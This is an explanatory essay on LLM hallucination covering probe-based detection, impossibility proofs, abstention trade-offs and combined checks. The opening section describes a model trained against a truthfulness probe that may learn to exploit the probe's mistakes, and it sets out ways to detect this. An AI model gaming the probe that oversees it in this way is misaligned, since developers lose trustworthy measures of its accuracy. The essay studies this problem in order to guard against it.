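After training, the old probe's score can't show whether the model improved, because the model may have learned to exploit the probe's mistakes. A developer can collect new answers, check their claims against outside sources, and train a new probe on the updated model's vectors. The table shows how to interpret the results if the old probe flags fewer claims after training.

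| Errors found with outside sources | Fresh probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Works | The model became more accurate |
| As many as before | Works | The errors remain detectable, but the old probe misses them |
| As many as before | Fails | This type of probe can no longer detect the errors |

A probe can stop working after a model is trained further, even if the probe played no part in that training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a study of four models in which a probe's average AUROC on new subjects fell to 0.376 after such training with reinforcement learning. But the paper's own probes, trained on mixed cases, worked even in a model that reinforcement learning had taught to answer falsely. An old probe's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the information has disappeared.

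Prasad and colleagues did part of this check. Their old reward probes chose equally good corrections, as judged by Gemini with web search, whether they ran on the original model's vectors or the trained model's. This is good evidence against the kind of collapse Yeung and Ramaswamy observed. However, Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, so any consistent mistakes it makes could affect both the reward and the final score. The team audited some labels by hand, but a different grader, or people checking a random sample, would provide a more independent test.

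They also suggest using a more expensive fact-checker during training whenever a probe's confidence is low. This would catch some incorrect rewards, but not those where the probe is wrong with high confidence, so a developer should also check a random sample of high-scoring answers.

Such a sample has to be fairly large. In Goodfire's experiment, the share of unsupported claims in the model's own text fell from about 27.6% to 24.9%. An evaluator would need to check roughly 2,000 claims from each model to distinguish this difference from chance, and more if errors cluster in the same answers.

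## What the proofs of unavoidable hallucination show

None of the methods described so far removed every error, and several papers offer proofs that no method can. The lower bound in the first section applies to calibrated base models, whereas these proofs also cover fine-tuned ones. The proofs depend on what counts as an error and which questions a model has to answer.

### Facts built to contradict the model

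Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They assume that a model is a program that always produces an output, that it learns from pairs of questions and answers, and that each question has exactly one correct answer. The proof has three steps:

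1. List all the models of some kind, such as all those that work within a certain time limit. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model.
2. List all possible questions.
3. Let the correct answer to question 1 be anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 anything other than model 2's answer, and so on.

The table shows the result for three models and three yes/no questions.

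| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model 3 | No | No | No |
| Correct answer | No | No | Yes |

Each model gets two questions right and one wrong. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, so every model on the list makes at least one error.

Xu and colleagues then strengthen the result by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors. A single model is a list with one entry, so for any model there is some set of facts about which it makes infinitely many errors.

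But the proof constructs its facts to contradict a model that is already fixed. It doesn't show that a model must be wrong about real-world facts, such as people's birthdays, which weren't chosen to contradict it. The constructed facts are also computable, so a different program could answer every question about them correctly. Xu et al. argue that their result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this doesn't establish that the real facts include those constructed to contradict a particular model.

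### Problems that no program can solve

The argument is stronger when the correct answers don't depend on the model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, bring together several such limits and trace them to problems that no computer can solve, limited storage and limited training data.

Their example of an unsolvable problem is the halting problem, determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a model answered yes or no to every such question and got only finitely many wrong. A programmer could put the correct answers to the questions it got wrong in a table and use the model for the rest. The combination would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A model that has to answer yes or no must therefore make infinitely many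 errors.

Mohsin and colleagues also restate the diagonal argument, but their proof that it yields infinitely many errors contains a mistake. For question k, they contradict model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. This is always k, so they contradict each model only once. Taking the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would fix the proof, since every model would then come up infinitely often.

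A model with a fixed number of bits can't reproduce every possible set of facts, because there are more sets of facts than there are models of that size. This storage limit can be very high, however. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, and a birthday takes about 8.5 bits. By this count alone, the model could hold about 15 billion birthdays, more than the number of people alive. A real model also uses its weights for much else, but lack of space is unlikely to be why it gets a particular birthday wrong.

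Missing data is a more likely reason. If a million facts with no pattern were equally common, the training data would need about 14 million random examples, on average, to include every one.

None of these results gives an error rate for ordinary questions. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. A model that was wrong only on questions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make six errors in the first million questions. The title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) expresses this distinction. Estimating a rate would require knowing how often people ask the questions a model gets wrong, which the diagonal and halting proofs don't include.

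### Valid statements and the full range of them

Another group of proofs concerns a model that learns only from valid examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes this as a game in which a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings, such as all true statements of some kind.

1. An opponent secretly chooses a language from a list that the program can consult.
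2. In each round, the opponent reveals a string from the language. Every string in the language eventually appears.
3. After each round, the program outputs a string. Nobody tells it whether the string is valid.

The program succeeds if, from some round onwards, all its outputs are valid and new. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one program can succeed with any such list, even an infinite one. This is surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many lists, no program can reliably work out which language the opponent chose.

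*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines how the program works. In each round, the program builds a chain of languages that contain all the strings so far, each a subset of the one before. It then outputs a new string from the narrowest language it has reached. After enough rounds, the true language is in the chain and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid. But the language the program picks from may leave out much of the true language.

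An example with whole numbers shows why this is hard to avoid. Suppose the list contains the set of all whole numbers, positive and negative, and, for every whole number a, the set of numbers from a upwards. If the opponent has revealed 0, 1, 2 and 3, the program can safely output 4, because every language on the list that contains those four numbers also contains 4. It can't safely output −1, because the language might start at 0.

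Now suppose the program must eventually be able to output all the remaining valid numbers and no invalid ones. The opponent can defeat it in three steps:

1. Reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the program rules out all negative numbers. If it never does, the opponent continues forever, the language is "0 and upwards", and the program has failed.
2. Reveal −1, then continue upwards until the program rules out everything below −1.
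3. Do the same with −2, −3 and so on.

If the program keeps ruling out the lower numbers, the opponent eventually reveals every whole number. The true language is then the set of all whole numbers, so the program was wrong each time it ruled some out.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a general version for models that learn from random samples. They define two requirements:

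- Consistency: as the training data grows, the probability that the model can output anything invalid, or merely repeat a training example, falls to zero.
- Breadth: as the training data grows, the probability that the model can output every valid string it hasn't yet met rises to one.

No model that generates text token by token can meet both requirements for a list of languages where identification is impossible. A model that met both could output every unseen valid string and no others. Another program could then identify the language by checking which strings the model can output, but Gold and Angluin showed that this is impossible for such lists.

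Both requirements are all or nothing. A model is inconsistent even if its chance of producing an invalid string is one in a billion. An ordinary language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it is inconsistent unless the program running it discards improbable tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often a model with wide coverage has to be wrong.

It also doesn't apply if training includes invalid examples labelled as such. Kalavasis and colleagues show that, with such examples, a model can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list of languages. They suggest that feedback after pretraining could therefore reduce hallucinations without making the output much narrower. Rejected answers in preference training and penalties in reinforcement learning provide this kind of feedback, but only for the finite set of answers that developers collect and grade.

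### What changes when a model can abstain

In Xu and colleagues' proof, any output other than the one correct answer is a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one even though it isn't a false statement. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers. It answers what it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the table is correct, the system never hallucinates.

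Xu's team accepts that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that once a model answers a question outside its training data, one can construct a world in which the answer is wrong. That world may not be the real one. A model that gives Au as the symbol for gold is right in the real world, even if the symbol is different in a constructed one.

The fixed table avoids errors only by leaving almost every question unanswered. It is also badly calibrated to ordinary text. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that abstention has an unavoidable drawback in some areas of mathematics. In a standard theory of whole numbers with addition and multiplication, some statements can be proved, some can be disproved, and some can be neither.

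Suppose a program answered "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. The set of statements it answered "yes" to would include everything provable and nothing disprovable. Logicians have shown that no program that always finishes can compute such a set. A program that never errs must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a disproof. There must be infinitely many of these, because if there were finitely many, a table could supply the answers.

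A program allowed to run forever could search through all possible proofs and answer when it finds one. But if a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, the search never ends, and the user can't know whether to keep waiting. If addition is the only operation allowed in the statements, a program can settle every one in principle, although Xu and colleagues note that the time required grows extremely fast as statements get longer. Imamura's theorem concerns the worst case and gives no error rate for real models.

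*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports a related theorem by Bastounis, in which even an idealised system that reasons consistently must hallucinate infinitely often. Here too, the system can avoid hallucinating by responding "I don't know". The impossibility proofs are therefore compatible with Kalai's reply, because a model that has to answer everything will make errors in some domains, but if it may abstain, it can avoid those errors by answering fewer questions.

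#### A model that only chooses

Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe launched in September 2026, restricts the possible answers instead of the questions. Exame's *Ele ajudou a criar o ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a model for structured decisions that returns a choice, a score or a probability rather than free text. TypeSafe's chief executive, the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida, claims that it can't hallucinate. Protos' *Meet Jev, the AI that claims it can’t hallucinate* objects that this follows simply from the format, because Jev picks from at most 255 preset options.

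Jev can choose the wrong option, although it can't invent a court case. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe trains it so that answers with a stated probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Even if this works perfectly, about a fifth of those answers are wrong. A wrong choice between "safe" and "unsafe" for a drug misleads someone who relies on it as badly as the same error written in a sentence.

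Kalai and colleagues prove a bound for this kind of question. If there are C options, exactly one is correct and the model can't abstain, then

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × m

Here m is the lowest misclassification rate any model of the same type could achieve on the Is-It-Valid test. With four options and m = 10%, at least 15% of the answers are wrong. The bound has no calibration term, so it also applies to miscalibrated models.

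Developers can add a form of abstention by sending Jev's less certain answers to a person. Jev still can't give answers that need free text, such as a legal memo or a name that isn't among the options. A single question can offer at most 255 options, which is too few to cover every possible birthday.

### Sixty known answers out of a hundred

A general chatbot has no list of the questions it can answer safely, so it has to rely on an imperfect signal to decide when to answer, such as agreement between samples or the output of a probe. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would get the other 40 wrong. If a confidence signal lets through 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the model gives 54 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. It withholds 36 wrong answers, but also 6 correct ones.

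Moving the threshold reduces one kind of loss and increases the other. The table shows four settings of the same signal. As before, the figures are invented and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Threshold | Known answers let through | Unknown answers let through | Correct | Wrong | Right answers withheld | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −300 |
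| Low | 95% | 30% | 57 | 12 | 3 | 45 | −51 |
| Medium | 90% | 10% | 54 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 18 |
| High | 70% | 2.5% | 42 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 33 |

Raising the threshold from medium to high prevents 3 errors but also removes 12 correct answers. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than four times as much harm as a correct answer does good. To reduce both errors and lost correct answers, developers need a better signal or a model that knows more. If the signal let through 95% of the known answers and 5% of the unknown ones, the model would give 57 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. If a search instead supplied half of the missing answers, the model would know 80, and with the original signal it would give 72 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

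The same signal is less reliable on harder questions. If the model knows only 10 of 100 answers, the medium threshold lets through 9 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. Half of the answers the user receives are wrong, even though the signal still blocks 90% of the errors. A threshold that works well on general questions can therefore fail in a specialist field.

### When combined methods share errors

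Adding a second check seems an obvious way to catch the 4 remaining errors. How much it helps depends on whether it misses the same ones:

errors left = 40 × P(first check misses) × P(second check misses, given that the first did)

The table continues the invented example with a second check that also lets through 90% of the known answers and 10% of the unknown ones. An answer has to pass both checks. If the checks miss errors independently, only 0.4 of the 4 errors that pass the first check remain on average, but all 4 remain if both checks miss exactly the same errors. The second check can also withhold correct answers that the first one let through.

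| Second check | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 4 | 50 |
| Independent of the first | 48.6 | 0.4 | 48.2 |
| Makes all the same mistakes as the first | 54 | 4 | 50 |
| Misses the same errors but withholds right answers independently | 48.6 | 4 | 44.6 |

Even the independent check lowers the net score, because it removes 5.4 correct answers along with 3.6 errors. It is worth adding only if the penalty for an error is more than 1.5 points. The last case is the worst because the user loses correct answers without any benefit.

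Methods that rely on the same stored facts are likely to share errors. If a model has learned a wrong date, repeated sampling, verification questions and a search trigger can all fail to catch it. Xu and colleagues treat a group of models as one larger model, so their theorem applies to the group as well. They exempt systems that use databases or search, because those sources supply information that the training examples didn't. Databases and search can correct a wrong date, but they don't make the halting problem solvable.

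Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested an instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient together with a gate, a program that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate averages three scores from 0 to 1: agreement between three samples, stability when the question is reworded, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average is below 0.45.

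Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions, 10 of which were answerable. The other 40 had missing, irrelevant or conflicting evidence, or pressed the model to answer without evidence. The table shows the share of all 50 questions on which each model hallucinated, mostly by answering when it should have abstained.

| Set-up | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
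| Neither method | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate only | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Adding the gate to the instruction made almost no difference here, although Hintsanen concludes that effective control benefits from both. The gate removed one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three errors, and the other two models had none left to remove. Those two models also each wrongly abstained on one of the ten answerable questions, with or without the gate.

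The gate's errors were mostly on conflicting evidence, where it let through 7 of 10 unjustified answers from each of the two newer models. When two sources disagreed, a model would pick one and consistently repeat that source's answer in words that appeared in the text. The three scores measure different things, but this mistake can raise all of them enough for the answer to pass.

The gate was more useful in a second test, on 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text. With only an instruction to abstain, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 of them, and the gate raised this to 100. However, the test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one, so it measures only whether a system abstains when it has no evidence.

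Methods can also reinforce each other if developers train them to work together. In Goodfire's experiment, training alone reduced unsupported claims by 10%, and the probes alone reduced them by 31%. If these effects had been independent, the combined reduction would have been about 38% (1 − 0.90 × 0.69). The actual reduction was 57%, probably because training had taught the model to make better use of the probes' warnings.

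Neither experiment directly measured how often two methods miss the same error. An evaluator can run each method separately on the same answers, then count the errors that both miss and the correct answers that either one withholds. Hintsanen's figures are too small to show whether the methods' mistakes are independent or shared. The gate alone let through 12 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 25 original errors, and 2 of the 3 that remained after the instruction.
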